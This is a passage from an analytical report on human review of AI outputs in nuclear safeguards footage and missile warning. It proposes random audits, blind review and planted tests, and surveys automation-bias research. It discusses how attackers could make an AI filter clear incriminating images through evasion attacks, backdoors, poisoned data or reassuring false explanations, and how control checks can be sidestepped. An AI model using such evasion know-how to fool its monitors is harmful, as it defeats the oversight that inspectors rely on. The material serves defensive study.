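Only about one flag in 211 marks a real diversion, but the arrangement still works very well against an operator who doesn't know how to fool the AI. Suppose a reviewer recognises diversion in 80% of the relevant images she sees. The probability that the AI flags a given diversion image and she recognises it is then $0.95\times0.8=0.76$. If the images are independent, the chance that all ten go undetected is $0.24^{10}$, or less than one in a million.

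Now suppose an attack makes the AI clear all ten. The reviewer still gets about 2,000 false flags, so her workload looks normal. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 44 from one batch to the next, so she can't tell that ten are missing. For a reviewer who sees only flags, the probability of catching an image is

$$P(\text{caught})=P(\text{AI flags it})\times P(\text{reviewer recognises it, if flagged})$$

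A successful evasion sets the first factor to zero, so the product is zero no matter how skilled the reviewer is or how many more reviewers are hired to check the flagged images.

She might still find the diversion by luck. The AI could wrongly flag a neighbouring picture, or another camera could record the same movement from an angle the attack didn't cover. But an inspectorate needs a more dependable way to have people review images the AI has cleared.

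### Random review of cleared images

The IAEA's 2025 workshop recommended quality control of AI outputs throughout a system's life, and named auditing and testing among the ways to use AI responsibly. It did not set out a procedure for reviewing footage, so the measures below are proposals for inspectorates. The IAEA and Euratom may already use some of them.

The most direct is to review a random share of the cleared images. If inspectors check 10% of them and recognise 80% of the diversion images they see, each hidden image has an 8% chance of discovery. The chance of finding at least one of ten is

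$$1-(1-0.1\times0.8)^{10}=1-0.92^{10}\approx0.57$$

This costs 9,800 extra images. With the 2,000 flags, people now look at 11,800 images instead of 2,000, nearly six times as many. At two seconds an image, the extra review takes about five and a half hours, compared with 56 hours for the whole batch. Other shares give other bargains:

| Share of cleared images reviewed | Extra images | Chance of finding at least one |
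|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 | 8% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 34% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 57% |
| 25% | 24,500 | 89% |
| 50% | 49,000 | 99% |

A cheat has a 43% chance of escaping detection when he moves one cask, but if he has to move five casks in five separate months, his chance of escaping every time is about 1.5%. Random review is therefore much better at deterring a long campaign than at catching a single theft.

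The 57% also assumes that inspectors sample each of the ten images separately. If they sample whole blocks of footage instead, and all ten images fall in one block, they have only a 10% chance of opening it. Euratom's tool raises the same problem because it sorts footage into events. Reviewing 10% of the 689 events it set aside would add about 69 events to the 11 it flagged and still save 89% of the original work. But inspectors would have only an 8% chance of discovering a single hidden event, and raising that to 57% would mean reviewing about 71% of the events set aside.

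Scattered single images spread the risk better but are harder to judge. A cask beside a pool looks much the same whether or not the operator declared the transfer. If reviewers recognised only 20% of the diversion images, the chance of finding one would fall from 57% to 18%. A sensible compromise would be to draw single images, give reviewers the declared schedule, and let them open the surrounding footage whenever an image looks odd.

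A review that finds nothing does not rule out diversion. If 36 images of diversion were hidden, the same reviewers checking a 10% sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Anyone who might tamper with the AI must also not be able to influence which images are sampled. If the server that runs the model also chooses the sample, an intruder who controls the server can leave out the incriminating images. It is safer to draw the sample from the signed images before the AI processes them.

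Random review should catch an evasion attack, a backdoor or an ordinary miss if a person can see what the AI did not. It will usually fail to catch a replay, which looks normal to people too.

If AI saves anything like the labour its developers claim, an inspectorate could use some of the saved time to review random images and still save a lot of labour overall. Grossi told NDTV that the agency can't hire 50 more inspectors for each new reactor, which may limit how many more images people can review, but the number of cameras has grown slowly, from over 1,300 in 2021, according to the IAEA, to nearly 1,400 in 2025, according to Xinhua.

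### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who knows that an image comes from the cleared pile has a reason to skim it. An inspectorate could avoid this by mixing the 9,800 sampled images with the 2,000 flagged ones, in random order and with no mark to tell them apart. The reviewer would record her own judgement of each image before seeing the AI's.

This is meant to catch automation bias, and it should work in both directions, because she might otherwise accept the AI's false flags as readily as its false clearances. Each time she sees a cask in an image that the AI cleared, the inspectorate can also record a missed detection that it would otherwise never have counted.

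Judging first is slower, because she has to search each picture without a hint about where to look. It also doesn't help with images that never enter the mixture, so it has to be combined with random review.

### Uncertainty and explanations

After the reviewer has made her own judgment, the software can show its level of confidence and which parts of the input influenced its result. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) gives the example of an analyst who asks how many buildings are in a picture and receives a count with an estimate of its uncertainty. If the answer is "12, but possibly 9 to 15", the analyst knows to count again.

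Gastelum and colleagues overlaid a heat map on each surveillance image to mark the areas that differed most from their network's prediction. They asked their audience whether inspectors would prefer this to side-by-side images or graphs of the anomaly score. An overlay should help a reviewer notice when the model has flagged an image for the wrong reason. If the bright patch covers the reflection of a strobe light and not the cask, she can dismiss the flag in seconds.

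Showing reviewers the model's uncertainty and a heat map is a much weaker defence against a deliberate attack than against ordinary errors. An attacker can optimise an altered picture until the model is confident in the wrong answer, so the display may show very little uncertainty. The heat map doesn't help if nobody opens the image. An inspectorate could have people review the cleared images with the highest scores, because those came closest to an alarm. That would catch ordinary near misses, but not an image whose score an attacker had pushed well below the threshold. A random draw could still select that image because it ignores the score.

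Written explanations need even more caution. The IAEA's workshop described plausible but completely wrong answers as an inevitable feature of the language models of early 2025. If a tool that accepts typed questions also explains in fluent prose why a scene is harmless, the reviewer should treat the explanation as another claim to check.

### A second reviewer

European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each X-ray independently. An inspectorate could do the same with surveillance images, to catch one reviewer's lapse or an insider who deliberately clears incriminating ones. For this to work, the second reviewer must not know the first one's answer, and neither should choose the other.

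If two reviewers each recognise 80% of diversion images and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will recognise 96%. But double review is a poor use of time for finding diversion images hidden among the cleared ones, because the main problem with cleared images is that nobody opens them. If ten are hidden, having two people review the same 10% of cleared images raises the chance of finding at least one from 57% to about 64%. With the same labour, one person could review 20% of the images, which raises the chance to about 83%.

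A second reviewer makes more sense for flagged events that could lead to an accusation, and for a small, unpredictable share of other events as a check on insiders. In the EU, Euratom and the IAEA both carry out inspections, and each could review the same footage. But staff from both helped develop NGSR and Euratom's AI tool, and if the two inspectorates relied on the same filter, a weakness in it would affect both reviews.

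### Planted test cases

All of these calculations rest on the guess that reviewers recognise 80% of what they see, and genuine diversions are too rare to test that guess. Airports face the same problem with bombs in luggage, so they insert false images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners examine.

An inspectorate could likewise stage diversions in a mock-up and plant the pictures in its reviewers' work. If the reviewers found 40 of 50 staged diversions, their true detection rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. In the worked example, a 10% review would then have between about a 50% and 61% chance of succeeding. A falling score would suggest that the reviewers were tired or careless, or that the images were too poor for anybody to judge.

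The same pictures can test the AI. Gastelum and colleagues planned to insert anomalous frames into footage to see how their network responded. If a model that normally flags 19 out of 20 planted cases flags only 8, somebody may have swapped or damaged it, or the facility's lighting may have changed. The test would miss a backdoor or an evasion attack confined to one cask, because neither would change the score.

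Planted cases are also limited to what their designers thought of. Shoman notes that models trained on known kinds of anomaly often do badly on unfamiliar ones, and reports preliminary signs that adding random variation to synthetic examples helps. Shoman's work used records of nuclear material, but varying the staged scenes is probably good practice for images too.

The planted pictures have to look real to the reviewer but must not count as evidence against a state. Test data can cause a false alarm if they enter a working system unannounced, as a training tape did in the United States in 1979. Each planted picture would need a record, kept from the reviewers, so that it can be removed before anyone writes a safeguards report or calls the plant.

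### Challenging the machine

If a reviewer finds a cask in a picture that the AI cleared, correcting only that label would leave the cause unfixed and could destroy the best clue to an attack. She needs to report the error to someone with the authority to stop relying on the model until the inspectorate knows why it failed.

Casado-Coscolla and colleagues train a separate model for each camera view, so Euratom could suspend one model and have people review everything it had cleared since its last successful test. Specialists could run the picture it got wrong through a trusted copy of the model. A different answer would suggest that someone had tampered with the installed version. If both copies made the same mistake, specialists would next check the training examples, starting with who labelled the similar ones and whether the software had copied a wrong label to many others.

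This review should catch poisoned training data and other lasting faults, which would otherwise hide the next event too. It works only if reviewers know enough about AI to doubt it and can speak up without being penalized. The IAEA lists improving its staff's AI literacy among its top priorities for outside support. The team that built the model shouldn't be able to close the case alone, because it has an interest in calling the miss a fluke.

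The inspectorate also has to keep the investigation quiet. If it immediately asks the plant about the missed cask, the operator learns that the deception failed and roughly when the inspectors noticed. Unless the material is about to disappear, the inspectors may do better to check the model and the older footage first.

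## Whether people notice what the machine gets wrong

People who check an AI's work catch its false alarms more easily than its missed detections, and they catch fewer of both as the AI becomes more accurate. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories found this pattern in tasks modelled on safeguards work, and studies from aviation and medicine mostly agree. Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary errors, and only a handful of experiments test whether people notice errors that somebody chose in order to deceive.

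### Sandia's search tasks

In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked people to look at one picture at a time and say whether it contained a target. In one task, the target was a grey letter T with a centred crossbar, on a cloudy grey background among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. This task needs no special knowledge but relies on the same kind of visual search as scanning a satellite picture. In the other task, the target was a hyperboloid cooling tower, and the photographs also showed windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam.

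Some people had no help, while others saw a box around whatever an AI had supposedly identified as a target. According to a presentation on the project, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) made up the outputs instead of using a real AI so that they could control the errors. A box could appear on the wrong object, a real target could go unmarked, or both could happen in the same picture. The combined error resembles an obvious trick, in which a decoy is flagged while the real object stands elsewhere, but the researchers give no separate result for it.

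Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A few nuclear fuel experts from Sandia also did the cooling-tower task. The researchers don't say how many people were in either group.

Without help, people gave the right answer for 79% of the T pictures. Help from a simulated AI raised that figure even when the AI was right only half the time, and more accurate help raised it further. Such a poor AI can be useful because a person needs only a glance at a box to see whether the object inside it is a T.

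Targets that the AI fails to mark are much harder to notice, because the person has to search the whole picture and an AI that is usually right gives them a reason not to. People missed 28% of targets in a baseline test without help, but with the AI's help they often missed more than half of the targets it had failed to mark. As the AI became more accurate, people answered faster and noticed a smaller share of its errors. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the AI made only one type of error.

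In slides on the same work, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2022) report that wrong outputs did not hurt performance on the T task. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people missed more than half of the unmarked targets, compared with only 28% without help. The slides may describe a less accurate AI, or an average over several types of error.

### Why a better model can help a deceiver

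For ordinary errors, a more accurate AI is still the better choice. Suppose the AI misses a share $m$ of real targets and its user finds a share $r$ of the ones it missed. If the user accepts every correct flag, the two together miss

$$m(1-r)$$

A human-machine team can miss fewer targets with a better AI, even if the user trusts that AI more and catches a smaller share of its misses. For example, if a mediocre AI misses 20% of targets and its wary user finds 60% of those, the team misses 8% of all targets. If a better AI misses 5% and its more trusting user finds only 40% of those, the team misses 3%.

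Now suppose a deceiver can make either AI miss one particular container. For that container, $m$ is 1, whatever the AI's normal miss rate. The wary user overlooks it 40% of the time and the trusting user 60%. The recovery rates are invented, but Sandia's results suggest the same pattern. An inspectorate that installs a more accurate model will have fewer accidental misses, but its reviewers may become easier to deceive.

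Even this is optimistic, because Sandia's participants looked at every picture, including those the AI had not marked. Their results apply to a random sample of cleared pictures, but not to the ones that nobody opens. If reviewers recognise 80% of the hidden images they see, they have a 57% chance of finding at least one of ten in a 10% sample. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 40%.

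Gastelum and colleagues recommend a low alarm threshold, so that the AI misses less and flags more. False alarms are easier to correct than misses, and they expect an inspector with a doubtful flag to ask a colleague or a specialist. This is good advice for ordinary misses, but it helps against a deliberate attack only if the altered picture's score falls between the new threshold and the old one. Gastelum and colleagues also acknowledge that users stop paying attention if an AI produces too many false alarms.

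They also advise developers to aim for good rather than near-perfect performance, because quick deployment and a good interface are likely to help users more than a few extra points of accuracy. The experiments did not test deployment or interfaces, which makes this advice harder to accept.

### How much expertise helps

In the cooling-tower task, the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Novices benefited more than experts when it correctly marked a tower. But when it was wrong, novices did worse than those who had no help, probably because someone unsure what a hyperboloid tower looks like will defer to the AI's output. Experts did no worse with wrong outputs than without help.

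This is encouraging, since safeguards inspectors are experts. But the experts also became more accurate on pictures that the AI correctly left unmarked, which suggests that they treated a missing box as evidence that there was no tower. That habit should have made them less accurate when the AI missed a tower. The experiment included so few experts that it could easily have failed to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

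A larger study of specialists had less reassuring results. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, who chose the right rating for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were misled considerably more often, with figures of 80% and 20%.

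This result may differ from Sandia's because the task was different. An expert can recognise a cooling tower on sight, but rating a mammogram takes judgement. A safeguards reviewer does both kinds of task, since a cask is easy to recognise but it is harder to decide whether its movement is suspicious. Gastelum and colleagues also expect inspectors to behave more like novices when they meet unfamiliar equipment.

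Reviewers may also lose skill if they always have help. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else could have caused the drop. If the effect is real, it should worry inspectorates, because reviewers would get the least practice at searching the pictures that the AI cleared.

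### Searching for something that almost never appears

Reviewers of safeguards footage may work for years without seeing a diversion. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up on each picture sooner.

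In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They argued that people had pressed "no" out of habit before they could stop themselves, rather than failing to see the target. Wolfe's group then ran harder searches, in which the chance to correct made little difference. For safeguards, it seems sensible to give reviewers an undo button but not to expect too much from it.

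The effect also occurs in professional work. Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

The AI filter changes how rare the targets are among the images people review. In the earlier example of 100,000 images with ten showing diversion, one image in 10,000 is relevant. Among the images that the AI flags, about one in 211 is. That should make flagged images easier to search well, and the filter also saves time. But if a deceiver hides all ten from the AI and reviewers look at the 2,000 false flags and 9,800 cleared images, they can expect to see about one relevant image in 11,800. That is more than a hundred times rarer than the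 rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment.

Planted test cases could therefore improve detection as well as measure it. About 1,300 of them would bring the share of relevant images in that pile to 10%, and would add about 45 minutes of reviewing if each takes two seconds. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced misses in the low-target search that followed, which suggests that an inspectorate might need fewer. Producing hundreds of convincing staged pictures would still be a lot of work. If reviewers learn to recognise the staged hall, their improvement on the tests may not carry over to detecting real cheating.

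### Too much trust and too little

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues compared students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation with and without a computer that alerted them to events. Both groups could see the gauges, which were always right. Students without the computer noticed 97% of a set of events, while students with it noticed only 59% of the same events when it failed to alert them. They had evidently relied on the alerts instead of checking the gauges themselves.

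People can also trust a machine too little. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too heavily, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence also affected whether people changed their answers.

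The participants were members of the public making low-stakes choices, so the exact curve may not apply to an inspectorate. But the result suggests that a short training course could turn someone who trusts the machine too little into someone who trusts it too much.

Policymakers may trust AI too little at first. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through an imaginary crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it to study AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The players discounted information from AI tools and had more confidence in human advisers. Wehsener and colleagues say the size of that gap needs further study. They also found that policymakers knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating it.

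This is compatible with the Sandia results, because a player in an exercise meets an unfamiliar AI once, with nuclear war at stake, while someone reviewing routine pictures has seen hundreds of correct answers. Wehsener and colleagues expect that familiarity may eventually overcome the distrust.

Distrusting the AI does not protect against deception either, because a deceiver can exploit that distrust. The exercise and the interviews around it supported concern about a "liar's dividend", in which an attacker poisons some data and benefits when people doubt everything else as well. Leaders might then be unable to decide, or might escalate by mistake. An inspected state could benefit in the same way. If the AI correctly flags a missing container but the inspectorate ignores the flag because it no longer trusts the system, the state escapes detection without having to fool the model on that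 occasion.

Training doesn't reliably produce the right amount of trust either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model on written cases. All the doctors had previously completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85% on diagnosis, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in some cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, but its participants had the kind of AI literacy that the IAEA wants for its staff.

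### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report contained a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account came from four anonymous sources, and other outlets have mostly repeated it, so the wide coverage is still one piece of evidence.

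Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* gives CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and secret signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

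Nobody has publicly explained what prompted the closer look. Keating (2026) notes this in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* and says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because we don't know what the analyst checked or how they used the chatbot. The analyst may have checked carefully against a source that was also wrong.

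The second use of AI may have mattered more than the first. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. A standard report format could also hide the data's origin from the next reader. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, officials learned only on closer inspection that a chatbot had helped produce the report. Players in the tabletop exercise could discount AI advice because they knew which advice came from AI, but officers reading the ship report may have had no reason to discount it.

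The case also tests Sandia's expectation that organisations will catch false alarms as they pass them along. The organisation caught this one, but only after the report had circulated widely and the military had begun to act on it. A safeguards inspectorate works more slowly and would normally ask the state for an explanation before acting, so it has more chances to find such an error.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the underlying intelligence, responded to CNN. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Two senior House Democrats have since cited the near miss in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots. They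 asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

CNN's sources also described conditions that make such errors more likely. Different parts of the government use different tools and have no common standard for checking the results. Some officials said AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. One source said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

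In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, the Chinese AI specialist Tian Feng recommends the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. The chatbot had already combined at least two kinds of source in one answer, but that is different from having someone check whether each source supports the claim on its own.

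No published account suggests that an adversary caused the error. The incident is evidence that an AI's false finding can get past several people and start a military operation, but it is weak evidence of how well those people would handle deliberate deception. Someone who wanted to provoke a clash could try to get a similar result by planting a false cargo description where a chatbot would find it. They would also make sure that the obvious checks seemed to confirm the description, which no one does for a random error.

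### Whether explanations help

An explanation might have prompted the ship analyst to doubt the chatbot. Experiments with explanations have had disappointing results, though in theory a list of sources or a heat map lets a user see that an answer rests on the wrong evidence.

In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With the heat map the loss was 9.1 points, and the improvement could be due to chance, even though the map could highlight parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the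 diagnosis.

A heat map on surveillance images may work better than this, because a reviewer needs no medical training to see that a bright patch lies on a strobe light's reflection. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that explanations did reduce over-reliance on AI in maze puzzles when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. So an explanation is most useful when a reviewer can check it quickly. A link to the original manifest is more useful in this respect than a fluent paragraph on why the cargo must be nuclear, because checking the paragraph means repeating the analysis.

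Adding a person to an AI does not guarantee better decisions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

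When an attacker alters one picture and deceives the AI, a human reviewer is far better than the AI at judging that picture but may be worse at judging all the others. She usually has no way of knowing whether a picture has been altered. If she overrules the AI often enough to catch the attack, she will also introduce errors on the other pictures, which is another reason to have specialists investigate her disagreements with the AI.

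### Errors that somebody chose

Accidental errors occur where the model is weak, but a deceiver chooses which picture the model gets wrong and can try to pick one that a person will also get wrong. Sandia's experiments and most others in this field used errors that the experimenters inserted at a fixed rate, so they provide little evidence about whether people would notice errors chosen to fool them too.

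People usually do well if the deceiver alters only the image file. A reviewer who opens one of Farley and Katinas's altered pictures only has to notice the uranium cylinder, not the attack.

Image changes that fool models can also influence people slightly. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google found that such changes affected people's answers when a picture appeared for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked at pairs of pictures altered to push a model towards different labels, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the expected picture more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 256 brightness levels. But the effect was small, and making an inspector overlook a steel cask would take a much larger effect than swaying a forced choice between two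 nearly identical pictures.

A reviewer may see a physical pattern on a container without knowing what it means. An operator could say it is a label or damage, and a reviewer who had never seen an adversarial patch might believe that explanation.

The most worrying results come from forgeries designed to show people something false. In 2021 Qianwei Zhou and colleagues used a neural network to add or remove signs of cancer in mammograms. The altered images made diagnostic software misclassify 69% of the cases it had previously got right. Five radiologists tried to pick out the fakes, and individually identified between 29% and 71% of them.

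Mirsky's team built malware that inserted fake lung cancers into hospital scans, and tested the forgeries on three radiologists. The radiologists accepted nearly all the fake cancers as real, and most of them even after being told about the attack. The forgeries also fooled cancer-screening software. A second reader, human or machine, would have added little protection because the forgery had replaced the evidence both readers needed.

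A deceiver can also target a person's trust in the model. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a bail-decision model that used race and gender, and produced explanations that closely matched its decisions but mentioned neither. People with legal training were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these misleading explanations. A supplier who had planted a backdoor in an inspectorate's software could provide equally reassuring explanations with the software.

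None of these experiments used safeguards pictures, and no published safeguards experiment appears to have combined a working AI, trained reviewers and an opponent who chose what to hide. The opponent could use only a few deceptions, because a reviewer who meets several in an afternoon will start looking for them. If each reviewer saw only one, a study would need about 100 reviewers in each of two groups to have a good chance of telling a 60% detection rate from a 40% one. Few inspectorates could spare that many people at once, but they could spread the test over several years of normal work, as Evans and colleagues spread their mammograms over nine months.

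## Missile warning, where a deception must be caught in minutes

When a safeguards inspector can't explain a cask movement, the agency has time to ask questions and go back to the plant, but an officer who sees a missile launch on a screen can't send anyone to look. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. Missiles fired from a submarine offshore, or at a neighbouring country, may leave only a few minutes.

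The errors also have different consequences. In safeguards, a missed detection usually matters most. In missile warning, a false alarm could lead a president to start a nuclear war over an attack that never happened, and nobody can disable a US land-based missile in flight. Missing a real attack would be catastrophic too, but the United States could still retaliate from submarines at sea. A country whose few missiles sit in known places on land has more to fear from a missed attack, so not every government will weigh the two errors the same way.

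### How satellites and radars confirm each other

Infrared satellites usually give the first sign of an attack, because they detect the heat of a missile's engines from space. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it rises above their horizon. The United States has large warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain to cover the polar routes, and others in Massachusetts and California to detect missiles launched from submarines.

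The United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar, a rule called *dual phenomenology*. This works because what fools one sensor rarely fools the other. For example, sunlight on a cloud can register as heat on a satellite's sensor but gives a radar nothing to track, and the Moon can reflect a radar pulse but has no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect.

Both of these have caused false alarms. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the Moon rising over Norway. The radar station corrected the mistake before anyone told the US president. The political scientist Nathan Orlando describes the incident in the journal *Survival*, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*.

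Waiting for a second sensor takes time. Suppose a missile flies for 30 minutes and radar confirms it after 12. If analysts then need five minutes to check the data, and a launch order needs five minutes to take effect, the president has

$$30-12-5-5=8\ \text{minutes}$$

to decide before the missile lands. On a 15-minute flight that radar confirms after six minutes, the same steps would finish a minute after impact. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why short flights put so much pressure on the checks.

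Officers and leaders also have to confer in that time. Hays describes a series of conference calls, the first to assess the warning, the next to coordinate a response and the last to send orders. The 1979 alarm caused by a training tape led only to the first call.

### Where false data could enter

If someone tampers with one sensor's data before it is compared with another's, the other sensor may expose the deception. An intruder in a satellite's ground station could insert a false launch, but the radars would detect no missile. The false launch could still cause alarm for the first few minutes, before a real missile would come within radar range. A cyberattack that shut down the radars would prolong the period in which operators couldn't check the satellite data against radar. If the satellite and radar systems share a weakness, the intruder might be able to fake data from both.

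Once software has combined the sensor data, a single alteration can make every sensor appear to agree. The 1979 tape did this by accident, and officers discovered the error by contacting the warning sites directly. This is a good reason to keep a line to each site that bypasses the software.

New satellites complicate the comparison. The United States is adding many small satellites, which together are harder for an enemy to destroy than a few big ones. The existing infrared satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but Hays warns that newer networks may contribute data without it, and asks how much weight such data should get. A deceiver would probably start with the least protected source, and success would depend on how much that source could change the combined result.

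False information can also reach a leader from outside the warning system. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts. One raised the possibility of a faked recording of a trusted person. Others worried about false data meant to provoke a mistaken retaliation or to make a president doubt a genuine warning. These scenarios are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anyone has faked a nuclear attack in this way.

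### AI in use, in development and on paper

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's US warning systems as semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting them. Hays notes that satellites already used software to recognise the heat of missile exhausts by the 1970s.

In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. The US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with using AI to distinguish missiles from other objects. As with a filter that sorts surveillance images, an operator may never see a real missile if the software discards its track.

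In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a tool that would combine radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence, and show the result within five seconds of receiving the data. Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) lists the requirements, which include confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. That record could help against deception, since it might show an operator that two apparent confirmations came from one source. But the alerts must also be able to feed automated workflows, and no person can check the evidence in five seconds. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) gave 24 September as the deadline for bids, so the tool is still only a plan.

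Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command itself. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, though he considered its use in neighbouring systems all but certain. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so, but named no particular system. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as cybersecurity.

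The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that AI is increasingly part of systems that try to predict a launch before it happens. If so, the danger of deception would be greater, because radar cannot confirm a prediction before a missile is in flight. But the claim rests on a journalist's reading of contracts and officials' statements. There is good public evidence that AI to help process warning data is at least in development, but much weaker evidence for AI that judges whether an attack is under way.

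### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz recount that the alert came with the system's highest level of confidence and that protocol required Petrov to report it to his superiors immediately. Petrov decided the alert was false. He later told the BBC that he had phoned headquarters to report a malfunction.

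His main reason was that the satellites had reported only five missiles. A country trying to destroy the Soviet arsenal in a surprise attack would fire far more. Suppose only one in 1,000 real first strikes would begin with so few, but half of all faults would show just a handful. Seeing five would then multiply the odds of a fault, relative to an attack, by 500. Petrov needed to know something about nuclear strategy to see what the satellites' count implied.

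He also had doubts about the system, which was new, and said radar operators had seen no missiles. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

The Russian command posts that Podvig described had rejected a mistaken order because no crisis had preceded it. Petrov had no such reason to doubt the alarm in September 1983, when US-Soviet relations were terrible and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks earlier. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack. Nobody can know that, and they too could have checked the radar data.

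A programmer could have put Petrov's reasoning into the software as a rule that five missiles are too few for a real first strike. The stronger argument for having a person check the warning is that nobody had thought of that rule beforehand.

### Why a deliberate false alarm would be harder to reject

Petrov's false alarm was an accident, so nobody had designed it to fool him. An adversary who knew his story would show hundreds of missiles instead of the five he saw, try to fake the radar data or disable the radars, and wait for a crisis.

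The timing matters a great deal. Let $a$ be the chance of a real attack on a given day and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. If the system never misses an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{a}{a+f}$$

Suppose the system produces a convincing false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is real only about 1% of the time. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, an alarm is real about 91% of the time. An officer would be right to take an alarm much more seriously during a crisis, and a deceiver could take advantage of that. These probabilities are invented, since nobody knows the true ones.

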